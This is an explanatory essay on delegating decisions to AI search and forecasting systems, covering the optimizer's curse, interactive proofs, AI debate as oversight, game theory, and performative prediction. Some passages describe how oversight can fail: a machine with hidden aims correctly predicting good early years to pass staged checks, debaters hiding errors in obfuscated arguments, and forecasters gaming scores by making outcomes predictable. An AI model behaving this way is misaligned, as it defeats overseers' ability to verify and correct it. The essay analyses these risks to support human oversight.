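*Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) models an agent who can lie about a proposal's value and a principal who can pay to find out the truth. The paper mentions government policy as a case where checking may be expensive.

An agent can still be very useful if the principal can check one design. Suppose there are 1,000 designs, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being worth 100 and otherwise worthless, and inspecting a design costs 1. A ministry working alone shouldn't inspect any, because each inspection costs 1 and returns only 0.1 on average. But an agent who already knows which designs work can point to a good one whenever there is one, which is 63% of the time. Even if the ministry pays for an inspection every time, it gains about 62 on average.

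When checks are expensive enough, though, the ministry may do better to inspect nothing and choose the option that looks best in advance. Hajiaghayi and colleagues showed that neither approach is reliable on its own. If consulting the agent is free, a ministry that chooses the approach that suits its problem can always get at least a third of what the best possible arrangement would yield, or half if every option costs the same to inspect. But even the best arrangement may yield far less than a principal who could see everything would achieve.

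If the principal can't check any values, it can only permit or forbid whole types of option. Hajiaghayi and Shin report that no such rule can guarantee the principal a fixed fraction of what it would get with full information. A ministry in this position would have to rely on estimates, which cause problems even when the agent is honest.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a planner who chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. Suppose every option is worth 0 and each estimate is right on average, but with random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the option whose value is most overestimated.

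| Options compared | Average estimate for the best-looking one | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0 |

This also happens when the options differ in true value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, a 2019 post that explains Smith and Winkler's paper, gives a short proof. Call the chosen option k and the best one m. Because the planner chose k, the estimate for k is at least as high as the estimate for m. The true value of k is no higher than that of m. So the true value minus the estimate is no higher for k than for m. For m that difference averages zero, because the estimates are right on average, so for k it averages zero or less. The average for k is exactly zero only if the planner is certain to choose the best option.

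The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest. With three options whose true values are one unit apart, the planner picks the best 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. At three units apart, the planner picks the best 98% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.07. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

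The curse makes a threshold less protective. Suppose a ministry accepts any option with an estimated value above 3, and all the options are really worth 0. If the machine examines ten options, the chance that at least one will pass is about 1%. If it examines 1,000, the chance is 74%. A larger search was an advantage in the delegation model because the principal could see true values. When the principal sees only estimates, a larger search also produces more options that pass only because their value was overestimated.

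More search can still be worthwhile. If the true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of ten options appears to be worth 2.2 on average but is really worth 1.1. With 1,000 options, those averages rise to 4.6 and 2.3. The ministry gets a better option from the larger search but overestimates its value by more. The overestimate matters most when the ministry compares the winner with something outside the search, such as a familiar technology or doing nothing.

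Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one strategy in 10,000 gets a very high score by exploiting a fault in a simulator, such as a reactor model that omits the cost of waste disposal. A team that tests 100 strategies has about a 1% chance of finding one of these. A machine that tests 100,000 will almost certainly find one, and will then recommend it. The machine will do this even if it has no hidden aims and is faithfully searching for the highest score.

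### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the planner would have expected before seeing it. If the true values of such options average m with a standard deviation of τ, the estimate's error has a standard deviation of σ, and both follow the normal bell curve, the corrected estimate is

m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m)

Suppose past energy projects have been worth 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. An established reactor design has an estimate of 55 with an error of 5, and a new one has an estimate of 70 with an error of 20. The correction keeps 80% of the established design's lead over the average, which gives 40 + 0.8 × 15 = 52. It keeps only 20% of the new design's lead, which gives 40 + 0.2 × 30 = 46 and puts the established design ahead.

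The result depends on knowing the size of the error. If the ministry believed the new design's error was 10, the correction would keep half of its lead and give 55, so the new design would win. Developers of a new technology may well underestimate the error, since they can't allow for problems that nobody has thought of. The 2019 post proves that the correction removes the disappointment on average and leads to better choices when the planner's assumptions are right, but wrong assumptions leave some of the curse in place.

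People who make many similar choices can estimate the right correction from their own records. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) does this for online experiments. It combines the results of many experiments to calculate how much to shrink each estimated effect, allowing for differences between the experiments.

Another remedy is to make two independent estimates, choose the winner with the first, and judge its value using only the second. The second estimate had no part in the selection, so luck in the first does not inflate it. The ministry could ask a separate team to evaluate the winning reactor design from scratch. But if both teams used the same forecast of electricity demand, any error in that forecast would affect both estimates.

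### Checking an answer that nobody could have found

A principal can sometimes check an answer instead of relying on estimates, because checking can be much easier than finding. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not a prime number by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. Finding the factors had reportedly taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone in the audience could check the multiplication in a few minutes, without trusting Cole or knowing how he had found the factors.

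It is harder to check a claim that something does not exist than a claim that it does. If a machine reports a plan that reaches a goal, the ministry can follow the plan step by step. But if the machine reports that no such plan exists, the ministry has no single plan to check and might seem to need to repeat the whole search.

Interactive proofs offer a way round this. A verifier with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited power, and uses random choices to catch lies. Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess. The chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is less than one in a million.

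In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class that contains Bylander's planning problem (IP = PSPACE). A sufficiently powerful machine could therefore convince a much slower verifier that no plan reaches a goal, without the verifier searching for one.

Shamir built on a method that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had developed for counting problems. Suppose a machine claims that a plan succeeds in exactly K of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways that 100 coin flips could fall. The check works as follows:

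1. The verifier turns the rule for success into a polynomial with 100 variables, one for each flip. It equals 1 for every combination of flips that succeeds and 0 for every one that fails, so its sum over all combinations should be K.
2. The machine sends a short formula for how the sum depends on the first variable alone. The verifier checks that the formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to K.
3. The verifier replaces the first variable with a random number and asks the machine to justify the new total in the same way, using the second variable.
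4. After 100 rounds no variables remain, and the verifier calculates the polynomial's value directly and compares it with the machine's last answer.

If K is false, the machine has to send a false formula in the first round. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so after each random number the machine will almost always have another false total to justify, until the last step exposes it. If no variable is raised to a power above 1,000 and the verifier does arithmetic modulo a prime above 10³¹, the probability that a false claim survives is below 100 × 1,000/10³¹, or 10⁻²⁶.

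Shamir's theorem makes answers easier to check, but finding them may still take more computation than the machine can do. The verifier also needs an exact rule for what counts as success. We can write one for a formal model of a power grid, but not for a society's response to a new technology.

### Debate between two AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and each tries to win. The systems can argue in ordinary language.

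Suppose one system claims that a funding plan will succeed whatever happens. Its opponent names an event that would ruin the plan. The first system says how the government should respond, the opponent names a further event, and so on. The debate follows only one of the funding tree's trillions of paths, which the systems choose because they disagree about it. The judge only has to assess where that path ends. If both systems argue perfectly, a judge who can check only simple statements can settle any question in PSPACE.

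Irving and colleagues tested a small version of debate with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each picture. It identified 59.4% of the digits correctly from random pixels, and 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

In later experiments, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers. The debaters could quote from the story, which contained the right answer. Debaters arguing about what a technology will have done by 2060 would have no such text to quote.

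Long arguments can also hide errors. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into many plausible steps. The honest debater may know that one of the steps must be wrong but be unable to find it. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate to deal with this, in which one system breaks the claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent, but only if small errors in those estimates don't change the final answer too much. Long-range plans often don't meet that condition. In the reactor example, changing one estimate of error from 20 to 10 reversed the decision.

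Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) used four kinds of contest to estimate how well a weaker system could supervise a stronger one. When the stronger system was rated 400 Elo points higher, enough to win about ten games out of 11, supervision worked about 52% of the time with debate and less than 15% of the time with the other three. A ministry would want a far lower failure rate than debate's before committing to a national energy system.

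### Mathematical proofs and predictions about technology

Mathematics shows how far checking can go. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a language such as Lean, where each step is small enough for a program to check by fixed rules. In 2026 AI systems produced long proofs of major results in this form. A reader doesn't have to know what the AI system was trying to achieve, how many wrong proofs it tried first or how it found the right one. The checker rejects every false proof, even if the search produces a million of them, so there is no optimizer's curse to correct for.

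People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, because a correct proof of the wrong theorem will also pass the check. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, and experts can examine it themselves.

A claim about a technology's effects in 30 years has no such test. A machine could prove that a plan is the best in a model of the economy, and a ministry could check every step of the proof, but the proof would not show that the model was right.

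| Claim | Available check | When the answer comes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A theorem is true | A program checks every step of the proof | Usually within hours |
| A battery material stores more energy | A laboratory measures it | Weeks or months |
| A grid design can survive a calm winter week | Engineers simulate it with past weather and test parts of it | Months, though the whole grid remains untested |
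| A country will be better off in 30 years for having built that grid | Nobody can observe the outcome in advance, or see what another choice would have led to | After 30 years, and then only in part |

A ministry can check some of the machine's predictions early, as adaptive plans do, by committing more money only if the predictions for the first three years come true. This would expose many unintended errors in the model. It gives less protection against a machine with other aims, which could correctly predict three good years from a plan it chose because of the harm it does later.

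## What changes when rivals search too and forecasts are published?

The search methods described so far mostly assume that the search doesn't affect the events being predicted. For example, they assume that a ministry's prediction that a supplier will go bankrupt won't help cause the bankruptcy. This assumption is often false for technological choices. A competitor may try to predict the ministry's plan and do whatever would hurt it most. Publishing a forecast may also change how people behave, and that change may make the forecast true or false.

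### Two parties who predict each other

The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised the problem of rivals in 1928 with an episode from the Sherlock Holmes stories, and later analysed it with the mathematician John von Neumann. Carter (1988) quotes their version in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent. His enemy Moriarty has seen him leave and can hire a faster train. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. Each man has to choose where to get off without knowing the other's choice, and if they meet, Moriarty will kill Holmes.

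Suppose Holmes plans to go to Dover. Moriarty can work that out and go there too, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can also work that out, which gives Holmes a reason to stay on to Dover. Every further step of reasoning reverses the answer, so thinking longer doesn't help either of them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave each outcome a value to Moriarty, which Holmes wants to keep as low as possible:

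| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty gets off at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Their solution is for both men to choose at random with calculated probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. If Holmes goes to Dover with probability q, Moriarty's average payoff is 100q at Dover and −50q + 100(1 − q) at Canterbury. These are equal when q = 0.4, and Moriarty then gets 40 on average wherever he goes. By the same reasoning, Moriarty should go to Dover with probability 0.6. The two strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither man can do better by changing his strategy while the other keeps to his. Von Neumann had proved in the 1920s that every two-player game with a fixed total to divide has such a solution.

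With these strategies, Holmes has a 48% chance of being caught, a 16% chance of reaching the Continent and a 36% chance of slipping away at Canterbury, as he does in the story. Carter criticises von Neumann and Morgenstern for writing that Holmes was already 48% dead when his train left London. The figure describes his prospects before the journey, and afterwards he is either alive or dead. A planner who follows the best mixed strategy can still lose, and one loss doesn't show that the strategy was wrong.

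A small battery company that wants to avoid a large rival is in much the same position as Holmes if each company has to choose a market before seeing the other's choice. Choosing at random protects the small company even from a rival with far more computing power. As long as Holmes keeps to his 40–60 mixture, Moriarty's payoff will average 40 however long he thinks. But the choice has to be truly unpredictable, and Holmes has to know all the options and roughly what they are worth.

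### When one side can search deeper

A player who searches deeper can still win by finding options the other side has missed. If Moriarty realises he can telegraph accomplices at both stations, he will catch Holmes every time, and the mixed strategy that was safe when he could cover only one station becomes useless.

Randomness also gives little protection in games like chess, where the players take turns and can see the whole board. Perfect play needs no randomness, but nobody can compute it, and the player who looks further ahead usually wins. A weaker player who chose moves at random would mostly pick bad ones.

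The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, described another advantage in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960): a player doesn't have to assume a perfect opponent. Admiral Nelson judged enemy fleets by their record in earlier battles and took risks that would have been foolish against the best possible enemy. If he had assumed such an enemy, he would have settled for a long and indecisive war that he might have lost.

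In the Holmes example, suppose old cases show that Holmes gets off at Canterbury 80% of the time. Waiting there is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70 to Moriarty, instead of 40. A machine that could read every decision a ministry had published might find habits like this. But acting on the habit makes Moriarty predictable too, and if Holmes notices and stays on until Dover, Moriarty gets −50.

Records of past behaviour also go out of date as rivals learn. Wiener observed that old chess games become less useful as chess theory develops, and that a shrewd player may return to an older style, anticipating how opponents will change. He thought it futile to look for a policy that was best at every level of such reasoning. Mathematicians have since proved that in some very simple games where players don't know one another's payoffs, rational players almost never learn to predict one another,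 even approximately.

Most companies and countries also share some interests with their rivals. A game between them can have several equilibria, and a machine that finds them all may still be unable to identify the one the other side expects.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even without a rival, a planner's forecast can affect the outcome if people read it. Let p be the published probability of an event, and let f(p) be the actual probability once people have reacted to p. The forecast is right only if

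f(p) = p

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Unlike the problem Popper raised, this one would arise even if nobody ever made another discovery.

Morgenstern thought that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because people would react to them. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) challenged this view in *The Predictability of Social Events*, which dealt with markets, and Herbert Simon challenged it in a paper on election polls the same year. Both papers showed that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, as Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*.

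For a single probability, let f(p) be the actual probability when the published forecast is p. Since f(p) can't be below 0 or above 1, it is at least p when p is 0 and at most p when p is 1. If f has no jumps, f(p) must therefore equal p for some p.

Suppose a forecast gives the probability that a company will build a battery factory, and a higher forecast attracts more investors. If publishing a forecast p makes the actual probability f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, then a forecast of 0.4 is correct, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Publishing 0.8 would make the actual probability 0.6. Publishing 0.6 would then lead to 0.5, and publishing 0.5 would lead to 0.45. Each revision would halve the distance to 0.4, as long as people kept reacting in the same way.

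To get the forecast right the first time, the forecaster would have to know f, including, as Palacio-Vera points out, how far people will believe the forecast. If investors reacted half as strongly, f would be 0.2 + 0.25p and the correct forecast would be about 0.27. The existence result also has limits. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

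Some events have more than one correct forecast. Suppose 90% of drivers will buy cars with a new type of charging plug if they expect most others to do so, and 10% will buy them otherwise. A forecast of either 90% or 10% will then be correct if drivers believe it. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and gives bank runs as an example. A forecaster whom trackers trust partly chooses the future by deciding which forecast to publish, and can't use accuracy to judge which choice is better.

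Other events have no correct forecast. Suppose there is a 60% risk of a blackout during a cold week. If the published risk is 50% or more, the grid operator brings in emergency generators, which cut the risk to 10%. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, because nobody acts and the risk stays at 60%, while any forecast of 50% or more is too high, because the risk falls to 10%. The theorem doesn't apply because f jumps at 50%. Publishing a warning of 60% would make it wrong, but the warning would still be very useful because it would lead the operator to cut the risk.

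### Forecasts that are right on average

In 2020 the computer scientist Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues coined the term "performative prediction" for predictions that affect what they predict. They distinguished stable prediction rules from optimal ones. A rule is stable if no other rule would have done better on the data that resulted from using it. A rule is optimal if no other rule would do better when each is judged on the data it would itself produce.

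*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster who chooses at random between forecasts can be right on average even when no single forecast is right. The forecaster doesn't have to know f and can learn from the results of earlier forecasts. Its error falls with the square root of the number of results, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many results. This could work for a hospital that predicts heart disease in thousands of patients, but not for a country that chooses one energy system.

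Forecasts that are right on average may not be desirable either. In the blackout example, the forecaster could publish a figure just under 50% in 80% of cold weeks and exactly 50% in the other 20%. Blackouts would then happen in 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% of the weeks, which matches the average forecast. If the forecaster always published 50%, blackouts would happen in only 10% of the weeks. Over 100 cold weeks, the forecasts that are right on average would therefore lead to about 40 more blackouts.

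Perdomo's own example similarly shows that forecasts can be right on average but inaccurate. In it, an event's actual probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. Choosing at random between 50% and a slightly higher figure gives forecasts that are right on average, but their Brier score is about 0.25, the worst possible here. A forecast of 0 is slightly wrong, since the event then happens 1% of the time, but its score is only 0.01.

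### How to score a warning

The Brier score can therefore reward the wrong behaviour when forecasts affect outcomes. This table gives the average score in the factory and blackout examples, where lower is better:

| Published forecast | Actual chance of the factory | Brier score | Actual chance of a blackout | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 | 60% | 0.28 |
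| 49% | 44.5% | 0.249 | 60% | 0.252 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.25 | 10% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.26 | 10% | 0.34 |

For the factory, a false forecast of 0% gets the best score, which puts off investors and halves the project's chances compared with the correct forecast. As a reader commented on *Proper scoring rules don’t guarantee predicting fixed points*, the general reason is that a forecaster can improve its score by being more accurate or by making the outcome easier to predict, and these aims can conflict. A machine trained only to get good scores might learn to make outcomes easier to predict at the expense of accuracy, without anyone intending it.

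Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe a remedy in which the system, during training, moves its forecast towards the outcome but ignores its own influence on that outcome. In the factory example, it would settle on 40%. The method removes the reward for discouraging investors, but it can't produce a correct forecast where none exists, as with the blackout.

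A 49% forecast of the blackout leaves the risk at 60% and a 50% forecast cuts it to 10%, yet the two get almost the same score. A forecaster who believed the risk was 60% would expect a score of 0.24 by keeping quiet and a worse score, 0.34, by publishing the warning. The score alone is therefore not enough to judge a warning system.

The forecaster would do better to publish two figures, a 60% risk of a blackout if nobody acts and a 10% risk if the operator brings in the generators. Both can be right, because neither depends on whether the operator acts. The warning should be judged by the harm it prevents, minus the cost of the response. If a blackout costs 100 and the generators cost 20, the average cost is 20 + 10 = 30 with the warning and 60 without it. The warning is worth issuing as long as the generators cost less than 50.

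Successful warnings look like false alarms. After 100 warnings there would be about ten blackouts and 90 quiet weeks. The generators would have prevented a blackout in about 50 of the quiet weeks, and the other 40 would have been quiet anyway, but nobody could tell which weeks were which. Evidence for the 60% figure has to come from elsewhere, such as similar weeks when nobody acted or engineers' tests of the grid.

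### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

If machines can search deeper than people and their forecasts can change the outcome, it matters which parts of a decision people keep for themselves. In 1960, Wiener worried about machines that work faster than people can correct them. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner might go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

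A switch to turn off the machine would not be enough, because the owner also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared an owner who doesn't know this to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because they can't feel the position of their limbs. Wiener concluded that if people can't intervene in time, they must make sure beforehand that the machine has the purpose they really want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

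Wiener also feared that armies would train machines on war games, since a real war would provide experience too late. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a well-known program that learned to play draughts, replied in *Science* that September (excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, except for occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer has set. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears largely unjustified and said that computers had contributed greatly to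 human progress.

Samuel's reply doesn't answer the bottle-factory example, because that machine has no will and does exactly what its owner asked. The harm comes from an incomplete instruction and a late correction. His account also fits a program written line by line better than it fits a modern AI system, whose behaviour comes largely from training on examples that no programmer has fully read. But the benefits he recorded are fair evidence against avoiding automation altogether. Dafoe and Russell credited Wiener with stating the problem clearly and said that it remained unsolved (*Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

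### Which jobs should people keep?

People should keep setting the criterion, because searching cannot determine whose interests ought to count. They also need time to change it. If a machine had started deepening the village well as soon as it found the cheapest plan, the agency might have noticed the harm to neighbouring villages too late.

Machines can do much of the work of listing options and tracing consequences. An extra option does little harm if people can reject it, and it may be one nobody had considered. But officials would do well to write their own list first, so that the machine's list adds to their ideas instead of replacing them.

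Judging the futures is harder to hand over to machines. A machine can score millions of futures by the parts of the criterion that people have written down. People still need to read some of the futures, especially the highest-scoring ones, to check for anything objectionable that the score leaves out.

For routine choices that are easy to reverse, a machine can also decide within limits, such as a threshold for what it may accept. A person should decide when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. Rivalry makes this rule difficult to keep. If one country's defence system can respond in seconds and another's waits an hour for a minister to approve, the second country will be tempted to let its system respond without approval. One side can't easily solve this alone, so rivals may need to agree on which decisions must wait for a person.

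The danger is greatest in a crisis. Researchers who study nuclear strategy worry about AI systems that generate detailed scenarios of what an enemy might do next. Planners use scenarios to explore possibilities, but under pressure they may read a vivid one as a prediction, or even as a recommendation. Repeatedly simulating nuclear war could make it seem like a more normal option. An ambiguous troop movement could look like proof of hostile intent because it fits the scenario. If both sides then took precautions against simulated attacks, each side's precautions could seem to confirm the other's scenario.

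These risks are plausible, but much of the evidence comes from imagined crises and from studies of how people rely on automation in other fields. Other scholars argue that unemotional analysis could help leaders understand an enemy's position and find ways to back down. AI advice also may not always speed up decisions. In the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 simulation of a crisis over Taiwan, leaders delayed their decisions while they examined the reasons behind the AI's recommendations. Such delays might prevent a mistake or waste time they needed.

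In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026) gives a different reason for keeping people involved, which is that the process of forecasting is often valuable as well as the final number. He compares it to writing an essay, where someone who has a language model do the writing may get an excellent text but misses the thinking that goes into drafting it. Scenario planning similarly brings experts and decision-makers together to think about uncertainty in an organised way. Harford also cites research by Philip Tetlock and others which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

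This is a good reason for officials to make some forecasts themselves, but not to ignore a more accurate machine. They can write down their own forecasts before looking at the machine's, then discuss the largest differences. When a cold week is approaching and the operator needs to order generators, having an accurate forecast matters more than having officials practice making their own.

### Unequal access to foresight

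Harford is also uneasy that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems that may soon make highly accurate forecasts. He notes that people often make predictions to shape the future. A company that owned a trusted forecasting system could do this without publishing anything false. In the charging-plug example, it could publish whichever of the two correct forecasts suited its investments.

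Forethought, which proposed the automated scenario simulator, also worries about unequal access. If forecasting tools keep improving as users spend more on computing, those who can afford the most could outmanoeuvre or manipulate everyone else. They could also use their advantage to get richer and buy even better forecasts.

How serious this is depends on how much extra computing helps. In the funding tree, 900 times as much computing power would extend an exhaustive search by only two steps. Two extra steps would be a small advantage in forecasting the climate but could decide a contest with a rival. Better methods and private data could also matter more than computing power.

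Refusing to use such tools also harms people. In the blackout example, a grid operator who refused to use the forecast would leave the risk at 60%. Across 100 such weeks, there would be about 50 blackouts that the warning could have prevented. The people harmed would probably never know that a forecast could have helped them. Forethought argues more broadly that serious mistakes are much more likely while people understand so little about where advanced AI is leading.

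Forethought thinks the tools are most likely to do good if many people have them. Large organisations and intelligence agencies already know more than the public, partly because expert analysis is expensive. Cheap AI analysis of public information could reduce that advantage. If many people had similar analyses, it would also be harder for a government or company to mislead them about its motives. Forethought's best guess is that developing the tools would do more good than harm, but it says this judgement is worth revisiting.

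Even with wide access, some people would benefit more than others. Forethought expects governments and companies to be the main users at first, because the tools may need a lot of computing power and time to use well. Those with private information would keep an advantage, and they might become more selective about what they reveal. The tools could also help people plan schemes that benefit themselves at others' expense.

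Wide access would also make forecasts more likely to change what they predict. A driver who learns that a side road is empty saves time, but if every driver gets the same forecast and follows it, the side road fills up. The same could happen if every electricity company used one system to decide which type of power station would be most profitable in ten years. The system's developers would have to allow for the companies' reactions, and might need to give a range of outcomes depending on how many companies build the same type.
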